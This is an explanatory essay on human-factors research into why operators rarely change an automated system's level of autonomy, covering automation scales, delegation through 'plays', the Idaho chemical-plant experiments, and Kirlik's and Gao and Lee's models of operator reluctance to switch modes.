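# Why operators seldom change an automated system's level of autonomy, and what that means for design

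## Levels of automation and who can change them

Designers of automated systems often add a control that lets the operator change how much the system does on its own. In some trials operators almost never used this control, while in others they used it often.

The operator is responsible for what the system does, whether or not they are acting at the moment. Their work is supervisory control: setting goals for automated systems, watching them and stepping in when needed. Pilots flying on autopilot, technicians in power plant control rooms and soldiers with several drones in the air all do this work. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) already described a growing number of jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do.

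The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, summarises them. The operator plans the job before the automation starts, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the outcome for next time. None of these roles is specifically for changing how much the machine does alone. That change can be part of instructing if the operator makes it before the mission, or part of intervening if the operator makes it midway. It is probably harder to fit in midway, because the operator then has everything else to watch as well.

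### The ten-level scale

Suppose an operator has sent a drone to photograph a flooded village, and a storm closes the planned route. The system could (a) list other possible routes and let the operator choose, (b) propose one route and wait for consent, (c) announce a new route and fly it unless the operator vetoes it in time, or (d) fly a new route and report afterwards. These are four levels of automation, which differ in how much of the task the system does without the operator. Writers on robots and AI usually call them "levels of autonomy".

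The best-known scale of automation levels has ten steps and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table follows the wording that Chen and colleagues adapted from a later version, with the drone added.

| Level | What the computer does | The drone in the storm |
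|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator works out the detour and flies it by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | (a), with every possible route on the list |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | (a), with a short list |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The system shows one route, and the operator enters it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | (b) |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | (c) |
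| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator as necessary | (d) |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | The drone turns, and the operator learns why by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it "decides" to | The drone turns, perhaps without a message |
| 10 | Makes every decision, acts alone and ignores the operator | The drone turns, and the operator has no say |

The scale measures both the computer's authority and the information the operator receives, and its steps are not evenly spaced. Between levels 5 and 6, the effect of not responding changes. If an operator is busy elsewhere for two minutes, the computer makes no detour at level 5 but makes one at level 6 without anyone having checked it. From level 7 upwards the computer always acts by itself, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what it tells the operator.

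On this scale, the level changes only when the rule changes, for example when the operator tells the system to stop asking and start flying its routes unless vetoed. An operator who approves a route under (b) or vetoes one under (c) is working within the current level, and can do so all day without changing it.

*Designing by Degree*, a recent conference paper, notes that scales of this kind are still a common way to describe automation that varies during use, but that many of them fit badly with the decision-cycle models people use to work out who is responsible for what. Cars have a separate scale, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), and its levels are also open to dispute. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that the researcher David Kaber would have the human do more at level 3 than the SAE definition requires,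 particularly in navigation and monitoring.

### Four stages instead of one number

A single number for a whole system can't show how automation differs between parts of a task. The drone may be excellent at detecting the storm but have no authority to turn. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. For the drone, gathering means collecting weather reports, fuel readings and the positions of other aircraft. Analysis means working out where the storm will be in twenty minutes and whether the fuel will last. Deciding means choosing the route, and acting means flying it. The ten levels in the table apply to the later part of this sequence, the choice of a decision and an action.

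Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, defines the type of automation as the part of human information processing that the machine supports, and the level as the division of control between human and machine. Fielded systems mix levels across these types. The US Army's THAAD system for shooting down ballistic missiles has fairly high automation in information gathering, analysis and decision but low automation in action, so a person controls the launch (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007, *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*).

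An experiment by Rovira and colleagues, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, suggests that it matters a lot which stage a designer automates. Participants in a simulated battle had to pick out the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One form of help listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the judgement to the participant. Three other forms gave advice, as a ranked list of all the pairings, the top three, or the single best. The advice was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

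When the advice was right, participants chose more accurately than with unranked facts alone, and the gain grew as the advice narrowed towards a single answer. Reliable advice also made them faster. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell sharply with all three forms of advice, but not with the unranked facts. It fell further when the advice was 80 percent reliable than when it was 60 percent reliable, presumably because people who seldom see an error stop looking for one.

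Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate information gathering and analysis to a very high level, but should keep the automation of decisions at a moderate level unless the machine is nearly perfect. The experiment supports the first conclusion well, but the second is less secure because even the mildest form of advice, the ranked list, did harm when it was wrong. For the drone, (a) therefore covers two designs: a plain list of routes with distances and fuel costs, which leaves the operator to weigh them, and the same list ranked by merit, which already steers the choice.

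### Who makes the change

In the systems described so far, the designer fixes the level. When the level can change while the system is running, the name for the arrangement depends on who or what changes it.

In adaptable automation, the operator changes the level. Suppose the drone has needed the operator's consent for detours, as in (b). The operator now has three other aircraft to look after, so they switch the drone to (c), where it flies detours unless they veto them. Taylor's everyday example is the aircraft autopilot, whose level the pilot can adjust at any time.

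In adaptive automation, the system changes its own level of automation when a set condition is met. The drone might move from (b) to (c) after the operator leaves two requests unanswered. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists time and the operator's performance or state among the possible conditions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add critical events in the mission, models of the operator, and bodily measurements.

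Mixed initiative means that either the operator or the drone can change the drone's level of automation, for example by switching it to (c).

Writers do not always separate these terms. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo define "adaptive or adaptable" automation together, as support that varies with the situation instead of being fixed by the designer, and the National Academies use "flexible autonomy" to cover both. The difference matters here because an operator can neglect a level control only if the system has one. In a borderline case, the drone suggests a move to (c) and waits for the operator to agree. The operator still makes the change, so this is adaptable automation with a prompt.

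### Three controls that look alike

A drone control station may have many buttons, so a finding that operators ignored "the controls" could refer to any of them. Three of these controls need to be distinguished.

The level selector changes how much the system may do alone. Moving the drone from (b) to (c) is a use of it.

The input method is how the operator gives a command, whether by mouse, touch or speech. An operator who says "take the northern route" and one who clicks on that route have given the same order to a drone at the same level of automation. IMPACT, a control station for unmanned vehicles from a project led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, lets operators call "plays", which are named, prepared plans that they can start with one command and then adjust. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control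 Technologies (Impact)* that the approach supported the management of a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. A count of spoken commands in the IMPACT trials measures how often operators used the microphone, and it can miss plays they called with the mouse.

The query feature lets the operator ask the system for information or for its reasons. If the operator asks why the drone turned north, it shows the storm's forecast track, and its authority does not change. The ten-level scale obscures this distinction between information and authority, since levels 7 and 8 differ only in whether the operator has to ask for information. A related control sets the system's transparency, which is researchers' term for how much it shows without being asked. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested whether operators benefit from setting the transparency themselves.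 More transparency helped people use the automation accurately, but letting them choose the amount gave no benefit over a fixed setting. This is a reason for caution about adjustable controls in general, but it is not evidence about level selectors, because the operators were choosing what to see, not what the machine was allowed to do.

### Why make the level adjustable at all

High automation is useful in normal operation, mainly because it lets one person supervise more machines. In a simulation reviewed by Chen and colleagues, Cummings and Guerlain found that operators could command 16 missiles in flight before their performance suffered. Other studies put the limit for unmanned aircraft lower, and in many cases it falls as each vehicle needs more manual work. An operator with one drone can read a list of routes, but with twelve drones in the same storm, (a) becomes unworkable and (c)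 starts to look sensible.

The difficulty comes when the automation fails. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which participants supervised a simulated system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. The aid improved their diagnoses and their handling of a second task, but it was occasionally wrong, and about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who had worked at the highest level of automation also did worse when they returned to manual work. The National Academies list several names for this pattern. People who are "out of the loop" notice a problem later and take longer to understand it. The "lumberjack effect" refers to the whole trade-off, in which more automation improves results when it works but makes people more dependent on it, so they may do worse when it fails. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have also measured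 a trade-off of this kind.

One compromise, recommended by Manzey and colleagues, is to use medium levels of automation wherever people need to keep their manual skills. A fixed medium level gives people less help on ordinary days so that they are better prepared when something goes wrong. There is no formula for finding the right level. Sheridan wrote, in a comment quoted by EE World, that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective", and that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

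If nobody can settle the right level during design, it makes sense to let it change during use. The operator can then run the drone at (c) through an uneventful morning, return it to (b) when the weather turns, or fly a leg by hand now and then to stay in practice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo argue that varying the level, whether the operator or the system does it, avoids the over-reliance, loss of skill and poor awareness that come with a fixed level. They also report Billings and Woods's objection that a system whose level varies may be harder to predict. This concern is most pressing for adaptive automation, where a drone that needed the operator's consent an hour ago may now act without it.

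Adaptable automation helps only if the operator changes the level. If the drone stays at (c) from take-off to landing, its level is in practice fixed, and the operator is no better prepared for the failure than if there were no selector. There are four rival views on whether this is a fault and, if so, whose it is.

Defenders of adaptable automation think the operator should choose the level, and that if people don't use the control, it is probably badly designed. Others reply that leaving it alone is often right, because each change takes time and attention and risks an error. Another explanation is that people forget the control just when they need it, so the system should prompt them or make the change itself. Some researchers think levels are the wrong thing to offer. Among them, Jamieson and Skraaning report that human factors models have been of little use in predicting performance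 in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control.

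## The view that the operator should decide

A manager can delegate work to a capable assistant without losing control of it, giving orders in as much or as little detail as the situation needs and staying responsible for the result. Christopher Miller, of the company Smart Information Flow Technologies, and Raja Parasuraman, one of the researchers behind the four-stage model, wanted operators to be able to treat machines the same way. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), they argued that delegation can avoid many of the problems of automation with a fixed level and of automation that changes its own level. They claimed that it gives operators better awareness of the situation and a more balanced mental workload, and improves overall performance.

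The US Air Force Research Laboratory took up the idea for controlling drones. One of its researchers, Gloria Calhoun, later made her preference clear in the title of a 2022 paper, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation: Forefront of Human-Automation Teaming*.

### Workload, capability and surprise

Miller and Parasuraman's argument rests on a three-way trade-off between what the system can do, how much work the operator has, and how unpredictable the system is. An operator who flies one drone by hand over the flooded village has a lot of work but few surprises. To cover the whole valley with twelve drones, the operator must either work much harder or let the drones make more decisions, any of which the operator may not expect. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, accepts that if automation is to save any mental work, people usually can't be aware of everything it does and why.

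The right balance between workload and predictability changes during a mission. Over empty fields the operator may accept some surprises in return for less work, but near a rescue helicopter a surprise could kill someone. The dispute is over whether the operator or the system should adjust the balance. Adaptive automation does it for the operator, and Johnson (2025) finds in the meta-analysis *Teaming With Technology* that it reliably reduces workload. But it also creates the unpredictability that Billings and Woods objected to, because the operator has to work out how much the drone may now do alone. Operators who make the change themselves already know this, but they have to do some extra work.

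The claim about awareness follows from giving the order. An operator who has told drone 4 to photograph the village and stay south of the river knows the goal, the boundary and the aircraft before the task starts. The display can then mainly show how the flight compares with the order. Miller similarly argues that delegation should shape what a system communicates.

This argument works well for whatever the order covers, but much less well for everything else. For example, remembering an order from two hours ago does little to help someone notice that a fuel pump has begun to fail.

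### What the operator hands over

Miller's idea of a level is broader than the ten-step scale. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) says that a system has more automation when it can take on a bigger task, has more authority to act without approval, or controls more resources. (Despite the word "adaptive" in the title, the operator makes the changes.) "Photograph the village" is a bigger task than "fly to this waypoint" because the drone has to work out the waypoints itself. Moving from (b), where the drone waits for consent, to (c), where it acts unless vetoed, increases its authority. Letting the software draw on all twelve drones instead of one increases its resources.

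Miller lists seven settings for authority, from none to full. Most of them match steps on the ten-step scale, but in one new setting the machine follows the operator's own planning and only offers criticism or improvements. Each part of a mission can have its own setting, so a drone might need approval to take off, choose its route freely and only recommend how to take the photograph. Miller insists that some authority must go with the task, since delegation saves no work if the operator has to check every decision.

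Under Miller's broader definition, an operator who stops sending waypoints and orders "photograph the village" has raised the level without touching a level selector. Miller's prototypes mostly let the operator vary only the size of the task, not the machine's authority. Experiments with plays therefore show what happens when people can choose between large and small orders, but they provide only indirect evidence about a selector that changes what the machine may do alone.

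### How an operator calls a play

The idea of a play comes from team sports, where a coach can call a complicated move by name because the players already know it. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype, developed with Honeywell Laboratories, for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. An operator uses it as follows.

1. The operator names the play. The prototype offers three, one of which is "airfield denial", an attack on an enemy airfield. The software already holds a model of this mission: the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and may also have to suppress air defences.
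2. The operator supplies the places by marking a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map.
3. The operator adds as many constraints as they like. They can pick the aircraft, for example, or have them fly in formation, or limit their altitude on take-off. The software settles whatever the operator leaves open.
4. The operator presses "Finish Plan", and a planning program fills in the rest. If the orders are impossible, for instance because the targets are beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the program reports this.
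5. The operator approves the plan. In Miller's playbooks the software submits it for approval either before carrying it out or while doing so.
6. The operator edits the plan by changing its tasks or constraints. Miller's team designed this prototype for planning before a mission, and was still working on changes in flight. Those are harder because the software has to take account of what has already happened. A drone that is circling overhead doesn't need an instruction to take off.

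In extreme cases an operator can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. The later IMPACT control station divides the work in much the same way. When an operator calls a play to watch a building, one program recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel, another plans a route around no-fly zones, and a third warns the operator if the vehicle will arrive late (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*).

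Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate: setting a goal, giving a plan, listing things to avoid, listing things to achieve, and stating priorities for the machine to weigh. The combat aircraft prototype supported only plans and things to achieve. An operator could not invent a new top-level play or tell the aircraft to keep out of a particular valley, though in a storm that is probably the first order an operator would want to give.

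### Evidence from RoboFlag and drone simulators

Parasuraman, Galster, Miller and colleagues tested plays in RoboFlag, a simulated game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005) reports three experiments and a computational analysis. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, controlling them with plays, manually set waypoints, or both. The option to use both comes closest to delegation as Miller describes it, because a player can leave routine moves to a play and steer a robot directly when the opponent does something unexpected.

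The paper's title states the researchers' conclusion that the flexible interface improved the performance of the whole system. This supports offering operators a choice between large and small orders. It is weaker evidence about a drone station or a power plant, where a mission lasts for hours and the rare, serious event is a failure of the automation itself.

Later work at the Air Force Research Laboratory aimed to give operators still more freedom. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, wrote that designers should strive to give a delegation interface all the flexibility a human supervisor has. The laboratory's experiments give this aim mixed support.

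One of them, which Ruff and Calhoun (2013) summarise in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, compared ways of switching an operator's view from one drone's camera to another's. In the plainest condition the picture changed with no transition. In the automatic condition the view pulled out for half a second, hovered high above the new drone for two seconds, then descended over five seconds. In the semi-automatic condition the operator could look around from about 12,000 feet and press a button to start the descent. The transitions helped people decide where to point the new camera, and the results favoured leaving the overhead part to the operator. Ruff and Calhoun add the fair caution that a longer automatic pause at the top might have worked just as well, since the operators may have benefited from the extra time to look rather than from being in control.

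The laboratory also ran a series of simulations in which the experimenters set the level of automation. In a trial with one or three drones, participants took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because they spent time checking an imperfect aid's advice instead of planning the routes themselves.

In the next experiment, participants repeatedly had to assign new photography tasks to drones and then reroute the drones to carry them out. Each job had either low or high automation. People finished both jobs faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. These participants reported fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. People again did better with similar levels, and with mixed levels they made more errors from misjudging which job the machine was doing. Ruff and Calhoun warn that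 detailed adjustments of this kind could cancel out the benefit of automation.

This is a problem for the delegation theory, under which a separate setting for every subtask is an advantage. The operators in these simulations did not choose the mixture, and they might have kept track of one they had set up themselves. But an operator who makes several small changes during a busy hour still has to remember them all.

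### The Idaho experiments

Adaptable automation is attractive because it might combine the performance of a highly automated system with the alertness of someone working by hand. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) at Idaho National Laboratory call this a "goldilocks balance" in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*. They noticed that most earlier studies had compared only manual control with full automation, so nobody had shown that adaptable automation beats a fixed intermediate level. They report two experiments designed to test whether it does.

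Both used a simulated chemical plant, with a layout and demands loosely modelled on plans for small nuclear reactors. The operator heated water, mixed it with an invented chemical called Pantheradine, and supplied two customers who wanted different concentrations. This meant keeping seven quantities, such as tank levels and temperatures, within set limits.

The plant had four levels of automation. In manual mode the operator ran every valve and pump. In intermediate mode the system proposed a correction whenever a quantity was drifting out of range, and carried it out if the operator confirmed. In adaptable mode the operator could run each of several sections of the plant by hand or turn it over to the system. In automatic mode the system ran everything and the operator stepped in when it failed.

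In 2014, 101 psychology students each spent about an hour on the simulator. Compared with the fixed intermediate level, adaptable automation improved neither how well the students ran the plant nor their awareness of it. Le Blanc and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation. The students had little training, the plant needed constant adjustment, and many lost control of it and never regained it. The students also delegated a similar number of actions in both modes, so the two conditions may have been nearly the same in practice.

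For the 2015 experiment, the team simplified the screen, made the plant easier to stabilise and changed the adaptable mode to resemble Miller's delegation interfaces more closely. Sixteen laboratory employees took part for about ten hours each, and four of them had experience operating process controls. Before starting, each participant had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. They then worked at all four levels on each of four days.

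Every 20-minute run contained two changes in what a customer wanted and two pump faults. The table shows the average time that at least one quantity was out of range during the minute in question.

| Level | Before a production change (seconds) | After a production change (seconds) | After a fault (seconds) | Average number of shutdowns after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
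| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that adaptable automation fulfilled half of its promise. In normal operation, more automation was better, and the adaptable mode did almost as well as the automatic one. After a fault, more automation was worse. Adaptable automation was 4.5 seconds faster than the intermediate level after a production change, but 4.9 seconds slower after a fault.

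The figures also allow a slightly more favorable reading. After a production change, adaptable mode achieved 83 percent of automatic mode's improvement over manual, and after a fault it suffered 56 percent of automatic mode's deterioration relative to manual. This might suit a plant with frequent production changes and rare, mild faults. But it is still a compromise between manual and automatic control, which designers can already get by fixing autonomy at an intermediate level. Letting the operator choose the level was meant to remove the need for a compromise.

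The design of the plant may explain why it didn't. Both the production changes and the faults affected the mixing tanks. Automation helped with the changes, but operators coped better with faults if they were already running the pumps by hand. Operators who knew a fault was coming could have taken over the tanks in advance, but the experimenters made the faults unpredictable, and some pumps lost flow with no explicit warning. Being free to choose a level helps most when operators can tell when to change it, and these operators often couldn't.

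It is less clear that the operators had lost track of the plant. The screen froze three times in each run, and they answered questions about the plant's current state and recent events. They scored 5.81 out of 6 on recent events in manual mode, 5.74 in both intermediate and adaptable modes, and 5.73 in automatic mode. These differences are tiny, and nearly everyone was close to full marks, so the test may have been too easy to detect a loss of awareness. Part of the delay after a fault also arose because operators had to override the automation before they could adjust the flow of a pump on automatic, a step that a pump on manual didn't require.

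The averages also need some caution, because Le Blanc and colleagues report no statistical tests and studied only sixteen people, who differed widely in skill. After a fault, the best participant let the plant go out of range for 2 seconds on average and the worst for 35. One person had 23 of the shutdowns after faults, probably close to half of the total, so the last column of the table may largely reflect that person's difficulties.

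The researchers do not report how often people in the 2015 experiment switched sections between manual and automatic, which matters more for the question of non-use. Slow recovery in adaptable mode could therefore mean that people left the controls alone, or that they used them and chose badly. Automatic mode was also not purely fixed, because the operator could switch any single pump or valve to manual and back. In that respect the experiment compared two adaptable systems that differed in the number and size of the parts the operator could switch.

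Le Blanc and colleagues stress that they used simplified simulations and people with little or no background in nuclear operations. They recommend repeating the work with professional operators in a full-scale control room simulator. Their study is still the most direct test here of the promise of "the best of both", and its results count against that promise.

### Why a good control would still go unused

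When operators ignore the control, supporters of adaptable automation argue that it is poorly designed or that operators have had too little practice with it. Miller's requirements for delegation make both problems easy to recognise. The operator needs a language for giving orders that is easy to use, suits the time available and means the same thing to operator and machine. If changing the level means opening a menu and setting six subtasks one by one, a busy operator will leave it unchanged. The operator also has to know what the machine can and cannot do. Someone who has never seen a play run from start to finish has little reason to trust it with twelve drones.

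The Idaho results give some support to the point about practice. Across all four levels, the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, even though everyone had already trained to a set standard. The students had only an hour with a new control, which is a poor basis for judging it. These figures don't show whether more practice would make people change the level more often.

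Bad design is a less convincing explanation for what happened in Idaho. The employees rated adaptable mode the least complex and said it left them the most spare mental capacity, yet they handled faults less well in it than at the intermediate level.

On this view, designers should make changing the level part of giving an order. An operator who calls "photograph the village" should be able to add "ask me before any detour" in the same step, instead of finding a separate selector later. Common plays should need only a handful of selections, with further detail available to those who want it. The screen should compare the plan's progress with what the operator asked for. Ruff and Calhoun's results add a restriction to the theory: jobs that follow directly from one another should normally have similar levels, and if an operator sets them differently, the display should make this obvious.

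Training should cover taking work back from the automation as well as handing it over. The Idaho operators had the most trouble when a pump failed under automatic control, so operators should rehearse that situation with unannounced faults.

This explanation of non-use can be tested by giving trained operators a quick, well-made control. If the explanation is right, they should use the control often when conditions change. If they still don't use it, better controls and longer training will not be enough.

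## The view that leaving the control alone is often right

An operator may ignore even a quick, well-made control because the effort and risk of using it would outweigh the benefit. Every change of level takes time and attention and carries a risk of error, both in deciding on the change and in making it. If the drone's operator is about to be busy for ten seconds, it makes little sense to spend eight of them on the level selector.

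Alex Kirlik, an engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed this idea in detail in *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks* (1991), a report for NASA. He argued that an aid "can (and should) go unused". He used "aid" to mean automation that the operator can switch on to take over a task and later switch off, such as an autopilot or cruise control. Switching it on or off changes the level of automation for that task.

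Kirlik argued in *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* (1993) that an aid removes some work but adds the work of programming, engaging and disengaging it. He compared this to using a computer for a single multiplication. The computer calculates millions of times faster than a person, but nobody saves time by writing a program to multiply 28 by 34.

### Five pilots and an autopilot

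Kirlik's argument grew out of a simulator experiment that surprised the people who ran it. Young men from a university flew a scout helicopter over 100 square miles of partly wooded country for 30 minutes at a time, earning points by bringing cargo home and engaging enemy craft. They also commanded four friendly helicopters by typing instructions. Some worked in pairs, with one person flying full time, but Kirlik analysed the five who did both jobs alone.

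To use the autopilot, a pilot moved a cursor to a destination on a map and pressed a button. The autopilot then steered between the trees, but it burned more fuel than manual flight and its top speed was only 75 percent of what a pilot could reach by hand. A pilot could safely stop flying to type, because the helicopter coasted to a halt, but a scout earned nothing while it was stationary.

The experimenters expected the pilots to fly by hand most of the time and switch to the autopilot whenever they had to type. None of the five switched it on and off to suit the typing. Two left the autopilot on almost all the time, and one flew almost entirely by hand. The other two used both, but they were no more likely to be on autopilot while typing than at other times. The phrase "go unused" is therefore slightly misleading, because two of the pilots used the autopilot heavily.

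The timings suggest that pilots avoided the autopilot because setting it took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15. Some messages were also urgent, and a delay made it more likely that the pilot would lose a friendly helicopter for the rest of the mission. In an emergency, a pilot would have had to spend perhaps eight seconds on the map before starting to respond. Kirlik cites an earlier aircraft simulation by Berg and Sheridan in which people avoided an autopilot for much the same reason.

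### Kirlik's six parameters

Kirlik built a model to find out what the pilots should have done. Three of its six parameters describe the operator's other work, and three describe the aid. Kirlik scored everything relative to the autopilot, which earns one point for each second it flies.

| Parameter | Value for the helicopter |
|---|---|
| Time between the other tasks | 40 seconds on average |
| Duration of the other tasks | 10 seconds on average |
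| Cost of delaying them | Unknown, so Kirlik tried several values, including 0, 2 and 5 points per second |
| Time to engage the aid | About 8 seconds in the experiment, but Kirlik tried 0.5 to 10 |
| Time to disengage it | 1 second |
| The person's performance relative to the aid's | Varies by pilot, from about half as good to about twice as good |

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to find the best action in each of several situations that follow one another at random. The pilot is either on manual or on autopilot, and either has something to type or doesn't, so there are four situations. In each one the pilot chooses manual or autopilot, so there are 16 possible strategies. Kirlik used an algorithm to find the best strategy for each combination of values, but the main comparison is easy to do by hand.

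A pilot who flies 1.4 times as well as the autopilot and always flies by hand would earn 56 points in the 40 seconds between typing sessions and nothing in the 10 seconds of typing, an average of 1.12 points per second. Switching to the autopilot for each typing session would earn another 10 points, but engaging and disengaging it would lengthen each round. If engaging and disengaging each take one second, the pilot earns 66 points in 52 seconds, or 1.27 per second. If engaging takes eight seconds instead, the pilot earns 66 points in 59 seconds, or 1.12 per second, the same as flying by hand throughout.

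The next table shows the same pilot's points per second under the strategy the designers intended, once delay is included. That strategy has to beat 1.12 for always flying by hand and 1.00 for always using the autopilot.

| Time to engage | Delay costs nothing | Delay costs 2 points per second | Delay costs 5 points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| 3 seconds | 1.22 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
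| 8 seconds | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

Kirlik concluded that many of the pilots may have been right not to use the autopilot as its designers intended. His argument depends on how urgent the typing was, and he isn't entirely consistent about that. He first describes most of the messages as low priority, then calls high urgency typical of the task. The inconsistency doesn't matter much, because at eight seconds, even if delay carries no penalty, switching is best under his parameters only for pilots who fly between about 1.2 and 1.4 times as well as the autopilot. Even they gain less than 2 percent over the better of the two fixed strategies.

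The argument is weaker when it applies the model to these five pilots. Kirlik built the model after seeing the result, and he doesn't compare each pilot's flying skill with their strategy. A poor pilot who insisted on flying by hand would have been making a mistake, however slow the autopilot was to set up. Kirlik also admits that he can't tell from the data why two of the pilots switched between modes. He suspects they took over by hand near cargo because the map cursor was too coarse to mark the exact spot. If so, they did change the level of autonomy when it helped them, though not when the designers had expected.

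### When a switch pays for itself

The following calculation uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Kirlik's model. Suppose the drone's operator is about to deal with another aircraft and could meanwhile switch the drone from (b) to (c), so that the drone no longer waits for consent to each detour.

Net gain = bD − k(e + d) − m

Here b is the value gained per second of aided work, and D is the duration of that work in seconds. The operator needs e seconds to switch the aid on and d seconds to switch it off, and loses k for each second spent handling the selector. The operator also loses m by deciding whether to switch the aid on.

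Let b = 1, k = 2, e = 4, d = 2 and m = 3. Handling the selector then loses 12 points and deciding loses 3, so switching gains points overall only if the work lasts more than 15 seconds. If a better control halves e and d, the threshold falls to 9 seconds. Switching for a 12-second job would then gain 3 points instead of losing 3.

An operator loses points by deciding whether to switch, even when the answer is no. Suppose that with the original control nine busy spells out of ten last 5 seconds and the tenth lasts 25. An operator who weighs up the change every time loses 30 points over ten decisions. The one worthwhile switch brings in 25 points but takes 12 in handling, for a gain of 13, so this operator ends up 17 points worse off than one who never thinks about the selector.

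An operator who habitually ignores a control can therefore be acting sensibly, even though the control would sometimes help. That operator behaves just like one who has forgotten the control exists, so researchers can't tell the two apart by counting changes to the level of autonomy and have to ask operators for their reasons afterwards.

The habit stops being sensible if switching on the rare occasion gains enough. If the tenth spell lasts five minutes instead of 25 seconds, the single switch gains 288 points, far more than the 30 points lost to deciding.

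### Trust, self-confidence and inertia

The effort of switching can't be the whole explanation, because people also leave settings alone when changing them is easy. John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and one subsystem failed from time to time. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that participants could change these settings easily but rarely did so within a session, even after a failure. Some people tended to prefer manual control and others automatic.

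Lee and Moray explained the choice by comparing operators' trust in the automation with their confidence in their own manual control. People tend to use the automation when trust is higher and to work by hand when self-confidence is higher. In Lee and Moray's 1994 model, use of the automation also depends on the operator's personal leaning and on how much they were using it just before. The effect of recent use represents inertia, since an operator who is on automatic is likely to stay there even if nothing else favours it.

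In the dissertation behind this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that a time-series model of the two attitudes, together with personal leanings, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in use of the three controllers. These high figures need careful interpretation because a time-series model predicts the present partly from the past. When people rarely change anything, the past predicts the present very well, whatever their reasons for leaving things alone.

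Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, tried to describe the mental process step by step. In their model the operator holds a belief about how well the automation works and another about how well they would do by hand. Trust and self-confidence follow these beliefs with a delay, so that at each step

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × current belief + random variation

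and likewise for self-confidence. The smaller s is, the more slowly attitudes change. The operator's preference is trust minus self-confidence. An operator on automatic takes over only when this preference falls below −θ, and one on manual goes back only when it rises above θ. Between the two thresholds, people keep doing whatever they were doing.

A small example shows how this keeps operators in their current mode. It uses Gao and Lee's values, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, but the other numbers are invented and it leaves out the random variation. An operator on automatic has a preference of 0.2. A fault then makes the automation worse than manual control by 0.4, and the operator sees this at once. The preference moves halfway towards −0.4 at each step, to −0.10, −0.25 and then −0.33. It passes −0.27 only at the third step, which is when the operator takes over. Later the automation recovers and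 is again better than manual control by 0.2. The preference climbs back towards 0.2 but never reaches 0.27, so the operator stays on manual while mildly preferring the automation. In the full model, random variation would make some operators switch back.

Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who ran a similar plant over 38 four-minute trials, starting each trial on automatic. As the automation's faults grew, more people moved to manual, but they usually spent either all of a trial on automatic or none of it. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in the four conditions.

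Gao and Lee also checked individual parameters in the condition where the model's fit reached 79 percent. Removing the threshold made the simulated operators switch modes constantly, and the fit fell to 6 percent. Removing the delay in trust and self-confidence lowered it only to 77 percent. So, at least in this plant, people stay in one mode mainly because of the threshold, and the slow change in trust has little to do with it. However, Gao and Lee chose the threshold partly because it fitted the data, so the result describes people's reluctance to switch without explaining it.

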